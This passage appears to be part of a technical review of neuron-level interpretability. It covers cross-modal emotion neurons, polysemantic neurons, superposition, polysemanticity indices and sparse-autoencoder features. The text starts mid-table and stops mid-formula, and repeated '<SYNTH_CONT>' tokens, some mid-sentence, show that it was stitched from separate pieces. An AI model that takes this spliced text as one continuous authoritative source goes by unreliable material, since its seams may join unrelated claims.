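| Margin | −13.5 | +1.8 | −11.7 | +0.4 | −14.6 | +0.7 |
| Random neurons | +0.3 | n/a | −0.5 | n/a | −0.1 | n/a |

When neurons are selected by the deviation or the margin, the damage is large and mostly limited to the targeted emotion. The entropy score hardly works in two of the three models. Huo and colleagues used the same score to find the medical and driving neurons in *MMNeuron*, so the small effects they report may partly reflect that choice.

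Zhao and colleagues also amplified the selected neurons. Amplifying those chosen by the deviation and the margin raised accuracy on the matching emotion by 1.9 to 3.4 points and lowered it by less than one point on the others. When they selected neurons using one collection of recordings and switched them off while testing on another, the effects often carried over, though unevenly, and least reliably for neutral speech.

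These results are good evidence that groups of neurons matter for particular emotions, but they don't establish what the neurons respond to. People who sound angry often say angry things, so some of the neurons may respond to words rather than to tone of voice. This is the same problem as with the sign that says "dog". Recordings of one neutral sentence spoken in several emotions would help separate the two. In *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) used the Emotional Speech Dataset to select neurons while models produced emotional speech instead of classifying it. Listeners preferred the samples made with amplified neurons in 62% of comparisons on average, so neurons selected this way also affect how a model speaks.

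### Voices and faces

In August 2026, Zhao, Sun and colleagues asked in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* whether models use the same neurons for anger in a voice and in a face. They studied five emotions (anger, fear, happiness, neutral and sadness) in Gemma 4 12B, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, using speech from MSP-Podcast and photos of faces from AffectNet. For each emotion and modality, they used 100 correctly classified examples to select the top 0.5% of neurons by margin. They then tested those neurons on 150 other recordings and 300 other faces per emotion.

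The overlap between two sets is the number of neurons they share divided by the number of different neurons in the two sets combined. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.0025. The overlaps were small in all three models, but tended to be larger when the emotions matched, as with happy voices and happy faces, and were often close to zero when they did not. The mismatched pairs are a better baseline than random sets because they also account for neurons that are easily selected in general. The margin assigns each neuron to only one emotion per modality, so if the assignments for voices and faces were unrelated and evenly spread across emotions, a neuron selected for both modalities would have the same emotion in both only about one time in five.

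They then switched off the neurons selected with speech while the model processed faces, and switched off those selected with faces while it processed speech. The table shows the change in accuracy on the matching emotion, in percentage points.

| Model | Task | Accuracy when intact | Neurons from the same modality off | Neurons from the other modality off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
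| Gemma 4 | Faces | 60.5% | −25.8 | −18.1 | −0.3 |
| MiniCPM-o | Faces | 64.0% | −10.3 | −5.3 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Faces | 48.6% | −10.4 | −7.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 4 | Speech | 35.9% | −14.9 | −8.5 | −0.4 |
| MiniCPM-o | Speech | 27.5% | −5.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Speech | 36.9% | −11.7 | −7.3 | +0.1 |

Neurons from the other modality did between half and four-fifths as much damage as neurons from the same modality. Accuracy on the other emotions changed by about one point at most. This is strong evidence that the models use some of the same neurons to recognize emotions in voices and faces.

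The damage carries over surprisingly well given how little the sets overlap. The few shared neurons might cause most of it, or many neurons selected for speech might have just missed the cutoff for faces. Zhao and colleagues switched off whole sets, so their results don't distinguish these explanations. They would need to switch off the shared neurons alone, and then the rest of each set alone.

Accuracy was also low on speech. MiniCPM-o reached only 27.5%, when guessing among five emotions would give 20%. If it either identified the emotion or picked evenly at random among the five, about two-thirds of its correct answers were correct by chance. The researchers selected neurons using correct answers, so many of the recordings used to find MiniCPM-o's speech neurons may be ones whose emotion the model had not identified.

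Another possibility is that the neurons help choose an answer rather than detect an emotion. When the researchers amplified the face neurons in Gemma 4, accuracy on faces with the matching emotion rose from 60.5% to 76.9%, but accuracy on the others fell to 55.9%. Overall accuracy works out at 60.1%, almost the same as before. The model apparently chose "anger" more often without getting better at telling angry faces from others. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons in late layers may partly represent the decision. They consider it unlikely that the neurons merely promote emotion words, because the model had to answer with an option's letter and the order of the options varied. But a neuron could still represent "the answer is anger" without promoting the word or any particular letter.

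Models do not use the same neurons across modalities for every function. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, compared ten vision-language models and found that refusing harmful text depended on a small set of neurons, but found no comparable set for refusing harmful images.

### One concept or two responses

A neuron that responds to both angry voices and angry faces might carry the concept of anger, or two unrelated responses might have ended up in the same neuron by chance during training. Comparing matched and mismatched pairs of voices and faces helps distinguish these possibilities. If neurons combined responses at random, one that responds to angry voices would be as likely to respond to happy faces as to angry ones.

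In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same neurons respond to a concept in sound and in text. They used Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, with 24 labels for emotions, animal sounds, spoken languages and the speaker's gender. For each label, they gave each model recordings and, separately, sentences such as "The speaker feels angry." They subtracted each neuron's average activation for the other labels, so that neurons that are always active would not rank highly, and compared the 100 or 200 highest-ranked neurons for sound with those for text. In all three models, matching labels shared significantly more neurons than mismatched ones for emotions, animals and languages. Gender has only two labels, too few for the significance test.

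The researchers then used text to change what the model reported about a recording. To get the answer "angry" for a sad voice, they subtracted each shared neuron's average activation for "sad" descriptions from its average for "angry" ones, and added the difference to that neuron while the model processed the recording. This raised the share of answers with the target label significantly more than the same procedure on random neurons did for 18 of 24 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and only 7 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a written transcript of any speech, which may still reveal, for example, the original language after the neurons are changed.

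When Lin and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Omni toward "happy" during silence, it answered "happy" every time, compared with 20% of the time without steering and 45% with the most effective set of random neurons. The steered neurons can therefore produce the answer even when there is no voice to recognize. Switching neurons off gives better evidence that the model uses them to recognize sounds. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, switching off the shared neurons for a task always reduced performance on that task before it reduced performance on the others.

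Another useful test would be to compare a neuron's near misses in images and text. If a neuron in a model carries the concept "dog", photos of wolves and the word "wolf" might both activate it weakly, and photos of teapots and the word "teapot" should not activate it at all. If the neuron instead has separate responses to images and text, the near misses would probably differ, with wolves or fur coats among the photos and "dig" or "dot" among the words. Human concept cells set a high standard for this test. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues argue that these cells tend not to represent sensory features, particularly within one modality. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* uses a simpler criterion, that a shared concept should have the same average squared activation in both modalities. Two unrelated responses of equal strength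 would also meet this criterion, so it is still necessary to compare what the neuron responds to.

The emotion studies provide good evidence for groups of neurons, but a group's effects don't show that any one neuron carries the concept. A set of 2,650 "anger neurons" could include some for shouting, some for frowns and only a few for both. To show that a single neuron carries anger across modalities, researchers would have to find that it responds to anger in both voices and faces, that it responds similarly to near misses in both, and that changing it alone affects the model's recognition of anger in both.

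## Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts

One of the neurons that Xu and colleagues examined in LLaVA-1.5 responds strongly to both doughnuts and carrots. If these are two separate concepts, neither word alone is a correct label for the neuron, and an engineer who switches it off to remove doughnuts may also change how the model handles carrots.

### What counts as polysemantic

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to many unrelated features. It cites an artificial neuron, shown by Olah and colleagues in 2017, that responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies. Neuroscientists usually call the same property mixed selectivity.

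Barez and colleagues' definition of a polysemantic neuron also includes a causal condition. The neuron's activation must be large for each of two distinct concepts, and changing the activation must affect the model's behavior related to both. To show that the doughnut-and-carrot neuron meets this definition, someone would have to change its activation while LLaVA describes doughnuts and again while it describes carrots, and find an effect both times. Xu and colleagues instead judged the neuron by looking at the 50 samples that activated it most.

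Even what the neuron responds to is hard to tell from such samples, because several kinds of monosemantic neuron would also be active on photos of doughnuts and carrots. Here is how five imaginary neurons would respond to pictures chosen to tell them apart:

| What the neuron responds to | Doughnut alone | Carrot alone | Broccoli | Empty buffet table | Orange-brown cushion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
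| Food | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| An orange-brown color | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Doughnuts and carrots together | no | no | no | no | no |
| Buffets | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Doughnuts, and separately carrots | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Only the last one is polysemantic. The food neuron responds to a single broad concept. Xu and colleagues had to make the same distinction for a neuron that responds to airplanes and airports. They counted it as monosemantic but noted that one could see either two concepts or just "aviation".

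The color neuron responds to a property that two different things share. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a real example. ResNet50, an image classifier, had learned a mop-like concept that it used to recognize both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a white, mop-like coat. Someone who saw only the names "mop" and "Komondor" would probably call a neuron for this concept polysemantic.

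The neuron that fires only when doughnuts and carrots appear together responds to a conjunction. It has one meaning, even though describing it takes several words, as with "a person riding a horse". The buffet neuron responds to something else that appears with doughnuts and carrots in the photos, as roads do with cars.

Concepts can co-occur often without being correlated. If people and tables each appear in half of all photos, independently of each other, they appear together in 25% of photos but have zero correlation. If saddles and stirrups each appear in 1% of photos, always together, they are perfectly correlated but co-occur in only 1% of photos. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows mathematically that polysemantic features in sparse autoencoders result from frequent co-occurrence, whether or not the concepts are correlated. The result is about features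 rather than neurons, but it is a good reason to test neurons with pictures of single objects.

In text, a neuron that responds only to a word with two meanings, such as "bank", can also look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier research on polysemantic neurons did not check for this, so the share of polysemantic neurons in text models may be lower than it seemed.

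### The argument from superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the most influential explanation of why neurons would respond to unrelated concepts. The explanation assumes that a network could make use of more concepts than it has neurons. For example, LLaVA-1.5 7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, but its vocabulary alone has 32,000 entries, and many concepts worth distinguishing have no word of their own.

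The argument also assumes that each concept is rarely present. Most positions in a photo don't show a dog's head, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King. A network that gave each such concept its own neuron would leave most of its neurons inactive most of the time.

A further assumption is that networks code concepts as directions. One layer's activations at one token are 11,008 numbers, which define a point in a space with 11,008 dimensions. If the presence of a church always moves this point the same way, and moves it further the more strongly the network responds to the church, then the network codes "church" as a direction. A neuron that responds only to churches is the special case in which this direction lies along that neuron's axis. There is good evidence for such directions, but Barez and colleagues list concepts that networks code in other ways, so the assumption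 probably holds only for some concepts.

A space with 11,008 dimensions can hold only 11,008 directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in this space typically has a magnitude of about 0.01, since $1/\sqrt{11{,}008} \approx 0.0095$. If the network stored concepts along random directions, the presence of one concept would typically change the reading for another by about 1%. A hundred active concepts would change it by about 10%, which is tolerable, but ten thousand would change it by about 95% and obscure it, so the scheme works only if few concepts are active at once.

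Finally, the network has to remove this interference, which it can do with an activation function that sets small or negative values to zero. If all of this is right, a network does better by storing many more concepts than it has neurons. Their directions can't all run along the axes, so many neurons will respond to several concepts.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to store "doughnut", "carrot" and "church". It can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees apart, at (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). The next layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching coordinate of the concept's direction and adding the two results.

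| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for doughnut | Reading for carrot | Reading for church |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Carrot | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Church | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Doughnut and carrot | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, its reading is 1 and the others are negative, so setting the negative readings to zero gives exactly the right answer. When a doughnut and a carrot appear together, each has a reading of only 0.5. When all three concepts appear, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

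How much this matters depends on how rare the concepts are. If three concepts each appear independently in 1% of pictures, about 1% of the pictures that show any of them show more than one, compared with 57% if each appears in half of all pictures.

Neuron 1 has the same activation for a doughnut as for a carrot, so it would look just like the neuron in LLaVA. The layer's activations still distinguish the two foods, because neuron 2's activation is positive for one and negative for the other.

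Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress concepts in this way and then recover them. For a network that doesn't set negative readings to zero, the error is roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $I_i$ is the concept's importance. The first sum is the cost of leaving concepts out, and the second is the cost of interference. If all three concepts have an importance of 1, the arrangement in the table costs nothing in the first sum and 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 in the second. Giving two concepts a neuron each and leaving out the third costs only 1. Shortening the three directions lowers the 1.5 to 1 but no further, so this network gains nothing by storing the third concept. If the network does set negative readings to zero, the interference in the table costs nothing as long as only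 one concept is present, and storing all three is clearly better.

The trained networks behaved as this predicts. When a network had only two dimensions to represent five concepts of varying importance, it kept just the two most important if all five were always present. If each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. If each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

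The opposite pairs can mislead anyone who labels neurons by their highest activations. For example, a neuron could have an activation of 1 for doughnuts and −1 for carrots. Its top samples would show only doughnuts, so it would look monosemantic.

### What the argument doesn't prove

The activations in the table above depend on how we rotate the three directions. If we rotate them all by 180 degrees, neuron 1 has an activation of 1 for churches and −0.5 for the other two, so it looks much more like a church neuron. The rotation makes no difference in the small networks, just as rotating the residual stream makes none. But a real feed-forward layer has a privileged basis, so aligning a concept with a single neuron can help during training.

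Elhage and colleagues therefore describe two opposing forces. The activation function favors giving each concept its own neuron, and the shortage of neurons works against this. As concepts became rarer in their experiments, the less important ones started sharing directions first, and the most important ones kept their own longest. So superposition doesn't rule out a neuron in LLaVA that responds only to churches, but such single-concept neurons are more likely for concepts that matter a lot to the model's predictions than for obscure ones.

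Polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks with at least as many neurons as concepts, according to work by Lecomte and colleagues described in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). The weights are random before training, so several concepts may by chance start out closest to the same neuron. Noise, or a training rule that rewards sparse activations, can then keep them there.

This would happen often, because if 10 concepts each start at a randomly chosen neuron out of 20, the chance that no two share a neuron is only about 6.5%. Lecomte and colleagues proved their result for simplified networks and also observed the effect in trained ones.

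The doughnut-and-carrot neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition. Barez and colleagues still regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and point out that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a collection of neuron labels doesn't establish how many concepts a layer stores or how their directions are arranged. To demonstrate superposition, researchers would have to recover more concepts from a layer than it has neurons. The reason a neuron responds to unrelated concepts also matters in practice, because a larger model would help if the cause is too few neurons, but might not if the cause is chance in the starting weights.

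### How finely to divide concepts

Both the superposition argument and the judgment of whether a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts depend on how we count concepts. A layer with 11,008 neurons may have more than enough for broad concepts like "food" and "vehicles", but it has far too few if every breed of dog and every kind of pastry counts separately.

Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a feature. The loosest counts any function of the input, so "doughnut or carrot" is a feature and no neuron is polysemantic. Another counts only properties that people can understand, as Feldhus and Kopf's definition of a concept does. Elhage and colleagues prefer a third, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. By this definition, doughnuts and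 carrots are two concepts if a much larger model similar to LLaVA would have a neuron for each. That is hard to check, especially if larger networks also have neurons that mix concepts by accident.

It seems more useful to label a neuron with the description that best predicts how it responds to new inputs. "Aviation" predicts a response to runways, pilots and boarding passes. If the neuron doesn't respond to any of these, "airplanes and airports" is the better label, however closely related airplanes and airports are. The same test works for a neuron that responds to doughnuts and carrots. Both are food, so they are more closely related than animal faces and car bodies, but if the neuron responds to only these 2 of 50 kinds of food, "food" is a bad label.

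A description could also correctly identify what activates a neuron but be too coarse to describe the neuron's effect. If raising the activation makes the model write "flight" whether the photo shows an airplane or an airport, it makes sense to treat the two as one concept. If it makes the model write "wing" for the airplane and "terminal" for the airport, later layers must be processing the same signal differently, because the neuron's output vector is fixed.

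### Scoring neurons by their top images

Deciding such cases by eye doesn't work for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Dreyer and colleagues automate the judgment for models that only process images. They take the images that activate a neuron most (about 30 are enough), crop them to the relevant part, and use a CLIP model to turn each into a vector. A neuron's "clarity" is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors. To measure polysemanticity, they have a clustering algorithm split the images into two groups, add up the vectors in each group to get $s_1$ and $s_2$, and compute

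$$\text{polysemanticity} = 1 - \frac{s_1 \cdot s_2}{\lVert s_1\rVert\,\lVert s_2\rVert}$$

If one group shows boats and the other shows cars, the two sums point in different directions and the score is high. If both groups show dogs, the score is close to zero.

The polysemanticity score is useful for neurons with two themes, but it can be misleadingly low for neurons with many. Suppose a neuron's top 30 images show 15 boats and 15 cars, with a similarity of 0.8 between two images of the same kind and 0.5 between a boat and a car. Its polysemanticity score is 0.39. Suppose another neuron's top 30 images show unrelated things, and every pair has a similarity of 0.5. Its score is only 0.06 however we split the images into two equal groups, because adding up many different vectors gives nearly the same total for both groups. The second neuron does have a lower clarity (0.50 compared with 0.64),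 so the two scores need to be read together.

In user studies with more than 218 participants, the scores for clarity, polysemanticity and the similarity between concepts had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgments. This supports using the scores to measure how many themes people see in a neuron's top images, but it doesn't show that the network treats those themes as separate concepts.

Dreyer and colleagues compared several image classifiers and found that neurons in narrow networks such as ResNet18 were more polysemantic, as one would expect if a shortage of neurons caused polysemanticity. Adding a penalty on activations during training made neurons clearer and less polysemantic. Neurons in vision transformers, whose design is closer to a language model's, were less clear than those in the ResNets. But the cropping method didn't work for transformers, so Dreyer and colleagues used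 a rougher one, which may have left more distracting background in the images.

### An index with a chance baseline

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try to account for chance. They studied ResNet-50, another pure image classifier, in which a "neuron" is a channel of a convolutional layer. For each channel, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most, turned them into CLIP vectors, and sorted these into two to five clusters. They then computed three scores:

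- $S$ measures how well separated the clusters are.
- $Q$ measures how closely the clusters match the dataset's own classes.
- $D$ measures how clearly each cluster fits one text description better than the next best.

For each score, they estimated the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ that chance would produce, and combined the results:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \hat S\,\hat Q\,\hat D, \qquad \hat S = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S-\mu_S)/\sigma_S}}$$

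with $\hat Q$ and $\hat D$ defined in the same way. A channel at chance level on all three scores gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The multiplication means that a channel needs good results on all three to score well. One high-scoring channel responded to column-like vertical structures and to foliage, in about equal parts. A channel that responded to dog faces scored lower.

Gupta and Kumar are right to compare $S$ with a chance baseline, but theirs has serious problems. They rotate all the vectors together at random, which leaves every distance between them unchanged. The clusters should therefore be exactly as well separated as before, so the baseline can't represent data without clusters. Yet they report that $S$ alone perfectly distinguishes real channels from chance in the network's last block.

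$D$ doesn't measure whether a neuron's clusters represent different concepts either. It rewards clusters that are easy to name, but two clusters could both be easy to name as "dog". The results also depend heavily on the settings. When Gupta and Kumar switched to a different text encoder, the new $D$ scores correlated with the old ones at only about 0.21. Using 40 patches per channel instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at just 0.42.

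They also tested ten high-scoring channels by replacing the patch in each image that activated the channel most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range, while a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it significantly. Gupta and Kumar take this as causal support for the clusters. But the drop is puzzling, because a channel that responds to both columns and foliage should stay active when one replaces the other. The drop might occur because the new patches don't fit their surroundings. The experiment also can't show what the network uses the channels for, because it changed the images rather than the channels.

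### Yachts and convertibles

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead. They studied feed-forward neurons in CLIP's image encoder. These neurons have almost no direct effect on the encoder's output, and when researchers switch one off, others often make up for it. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore traced a neuron's "second-order effect", which is everything it contributes to the output through later attention heads:

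$$\phi(I) = \sum_{l',\,h,\,i} \bigl(p_i\,a_i^{l',h}\bigr)\,\bigl(P\,W^{l',h}\,w\bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ is the neuron's activation at image patch $i$, and $a_i^{l',h}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $l'$ gives that patch. The second bracket doesn't depend on the image. It applies the head's weights $W^{l',h}$ to the neuron's output vector $w$, and $P$ maps the result into the space CLIP uses for both images and text.

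Gandelsman and colleagues found that one direction was enough to describe each neuron's effect, although the direction could have varied from image to image because different attention heads may pick up the neuron. When they replaced every effect in a layer with a multiple of its neuron's main direction $r$, CLIP classified images almost as accurately as before. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images.

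Because $r$ lies in the space shared with texts, they could write it as a sum of text vectors $t_j$:

$$r \approx \sum_j \gamma_j\,t_j$$

An algorithm chose a few texts from a large pool and assigned each a weight $\gamma_j$. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the first four words were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet" (a convertible car), and the images with the largest effects showed both cars and boats. When the texts were full image descriptions instead of single words, the list included descriptions of a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff.

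The researchers set the number of texts per neuron in advance, so the length of the list is not evidence of polysemanticity. They needed about 128 texts per neuron to get close to CLIP's original accuracy, and a neuron with a single concept would also get 128. A sum of several words may be the nearest available match for a single concept that has no name in the pool. "Motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet" could all be parts of "expensive leisure vehicles", though "bullmastiff" is hard to fit under that concept.

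Gandelsman and colleagues also tested whether these mixtures affect CLIP's decisions. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, they found the 100 neurons that mattered most for telling the two apart and collected other words from these neurons' lists that pushed toward "deer". They then had an image generator draw dogs along with the things these words named, and removed by hand any picture that contained a deer or lacked a dog. On average, CLIP mistook 22.7 of 100 pictures for deer, compared with 0.3 of 100 when the words came from random neurons.

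For the other four pairs of classes, the rate was between 5.3% and 8%, still higher than with any alternative they tried. This is better evidence than a neuron's top images, because the lists predicted mistakes that CLIP then made. But it concerns groups of 100 neurons, and CLIP's image encoder is only the first part of a model like LLaVA. None of these three measures has been applied here to the language-model neurons that Xu and colleagues labelled.

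### Different concepts at different strengths

If a neuron has several concepts, it may still be possible to tell from its activation which one is present. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested this idea in text models. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream rather than feed-forward units. For each coordinate and concept, they computed the average activation $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, and assigned the concept the range

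$$[\mu - 2.5\,\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\,\sigma]$$

Suppose a coordinate's activation averages 6 for doughnuts, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and 2 for carrots, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean, the range is 4 to 8 for doughnuts and 1 to 3 for carrots. To remove doughnuts, we would set the activation to zero only when it is between 4 and 8, which leaves activations in the carrot range unchanged.

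Haider and colleagues did this for classes such as news topics and emotions, in the second-to-last layer. They selected the most active 50% of coordinates in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on the class they wanted to remove and on the other classes.

| Model and task | Whole coordinates off: target | Others | Only the range off: target | Others |
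|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, article subjects | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | −79.5 | −69.6 | −79.7 | −59.4 |
| Llama, article subjects | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

Zeroing only the activations in the target's range, instead of the whole coordinate, reduces the damage to other classes by up to 25 points while removing the target about as well. Part of this follows from the design, because the range covers about 99% of the target's activations, so the effect on the target is nearly the same, and other classes' activations outside the range are left unchanged. The experiment therefore measures how many of the other classes' activations fall outside the range. Most of the damage to other classes disappears in GPT-2, but in Llama they still lose 48 to 66 points,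 so their ranges must overlap a lot with the target's, even though Haider and colleagues describe the overlap as limited.

Activation ranges would probably not separate the two foods in LLaVA's doughnut-and-carrot neuron, since both are among the samples that activate it most. A small or partly hidden doughnut could also produce the same activation as a large carrot. And if the ranges are computed for a fixed set of classes, something outside the set, such as a church, could still fall into the doughnut range.

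### Several descriptions for one neuron

*NeuronScope* still describes individual neurons but gives each one a list of descriptions. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions of what activates the neuron, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when a comment begins with #". A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each remaining condition up to five times, and each time the method keeps the version that best predicts the neuron's activations.

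The neurons came from four layers in each of three text models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they had 4.5 to 5.5 descriptions on average, depending on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, they averaged 2.2 to 2.5. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.1, bringing it to between 0.39 and 0.66.

These averages count descriptions, and several descriptions can cover the same concept. One neuron in layer 5 of Llama has six descriptions, of which two are about code comments, one is about faulty code and one is about unfinished code. Another has separate descriptions for the town of Rolla, for towns known for an institution or event, and for towns in general. The last description covers the other two, so a neuron with a single concept, "towns", could have produced all three. The averages also come from the 200 neurons per layer that were active most often,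 which may well respond to more things than a typical neuron.

*NeuronScope* mainly compares descriptions before and after rewriting, keeping their number the same. This comparison shows that rewriting helps, but it doesn't show whether five descriptions predict a neuron better than one good one. A longer list can cover more of a neuron's activity even if the neuron has no clear concepts, so a fair test of that would have to penalize length or include inputs that match a description but shouldn't activate the neuron.

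*NeuronScope* leaves images and sound to future work. For LLaVA's neuron, a multimodal version would have to find "doughnuts" and "carrots" separately in both photos and text, then check that broccoli and buffets don't activate the neuron. Even a correct list of concepts would have limited use. In the example with two neurons, "doughnuts and carrots" correctly describes neuron 1, but someone who sees it activate at 0.5 can't tell which food is in the picture without also looking at the other neuron.

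## Whether sparse features are better units than neurons

In the example with two neurons and three concepts, neuron 1 responds equally to doughnuts and carrots, but each of the three concepts has its own direction. If real models store concepts this way, it makes more sense to label directions than neurons.

The directions are hard to find because no one knows in advance which concepts a model stores. Researchers often search for them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder's features are the directions it learns.

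### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first record a model's activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer, for a very large number of tokens. They then train a small network to rewrite each recorded vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Up to notation, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write this as

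$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $x$ is the recorded vector and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The vector $e_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and ReLU sets negative results to zero, which gives the feature's activation $f_i$. The $b$ terms are learned constants, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training minimizes

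$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes active features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The loss doesn't reward features for being meaningful, but researchers hope that the sparsest description of the vectors is also a meaningful one.

Suppose we train an autoencoder on the layer with two neurons, and it learns exactly the three directions for "doughnut", "carrot" and "church", with $e_i = d_i$ and no constants. A photo of a doughnut gives the vector (0.5, 0.87). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the feature activations are 1, 0 and 0. The reconstruction is (0.5, 0.87), so the error is 0, and if $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1.

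A photo with both a doughnut and a carrot gives (1, 0). The feature activations are now 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the reconstruction is (0.5, 0). The squared error is 0.25 and the loss is 0.35. The features for both foods are correctly active, but at half strength, so the reconstruction is half as long as the original vector.

Real models use much larger vectors. After layer 22, CLIP's image encoder represents one patch of the doughnut photo as a vector of 1,024 numbers. An autoencoder from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) turns a vector like this into 65,536 feature activations, only about 20 of which are above zero. It then adds up the directions for those 20 or so features to get 1,024 numbers again.

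Feature activations also don't depend on the choice of axes in the residual stream. If we rotate the stream and the autoencoder's vectors together, every product $e_i \cdot x$ stays the same, and so does every feature activation. A feature that responded only to churches before the rotation therefore still does afterward, whereas a coordinate that did may not.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

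The best-known feature responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in English and in other languages. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found it in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released in March 2024. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and the bridge feature came from the largest. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers increased the feature's activation, Claude steered its answers toward the bridge.

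The response to pictures is good evidence for a shared direction because the autoencoder was trained only on text. Claude itself must therefore change the residual stream in a partly similar way for the picture and the name. An autoencoder trained on both text and images could instead have learned a direction that was a compromise between the two. But Templeton and colleagues gave only examples and did not report how many features carry over to images.

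Anthropic publicly described the feature as a "specific combination of neurons". In this report's terms, it is a direction in the residual stream, which both attention and neurons contribute to.

Even the Golden Gate Bridge feature has a label that fits only its strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues found that it also activates, more weakly, on similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, argues that most of the time the feature is active, the text is unrelated to the bridge, and that naming features after their top examples gives a false sense of security. CLIP's "Ghana" neuron had the same problem, so switching from neurons to features doesn't solve it.

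Templeton and colleagues also used automated descriptions to compare features with neurons, and concluded that features were easier to interpret. Their paper helped make features the standard unit for this kind of research.

### Scoring how monosemantic a unit is

Pach and colleagues tested whether features are also more monosemantic than neurons in image encoders. They trained autoencoders on several layers of CLIP, using photos from ImageNet, and scored each unit by how similar the images that activate it are.

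A separate image encoder, DINOv2, turns every image into a vector, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between images $n$ and $m$. The unit's activations are rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If $\tilde{a}_n$ is the rescaled activation for image $n$, the monosemanticity score is

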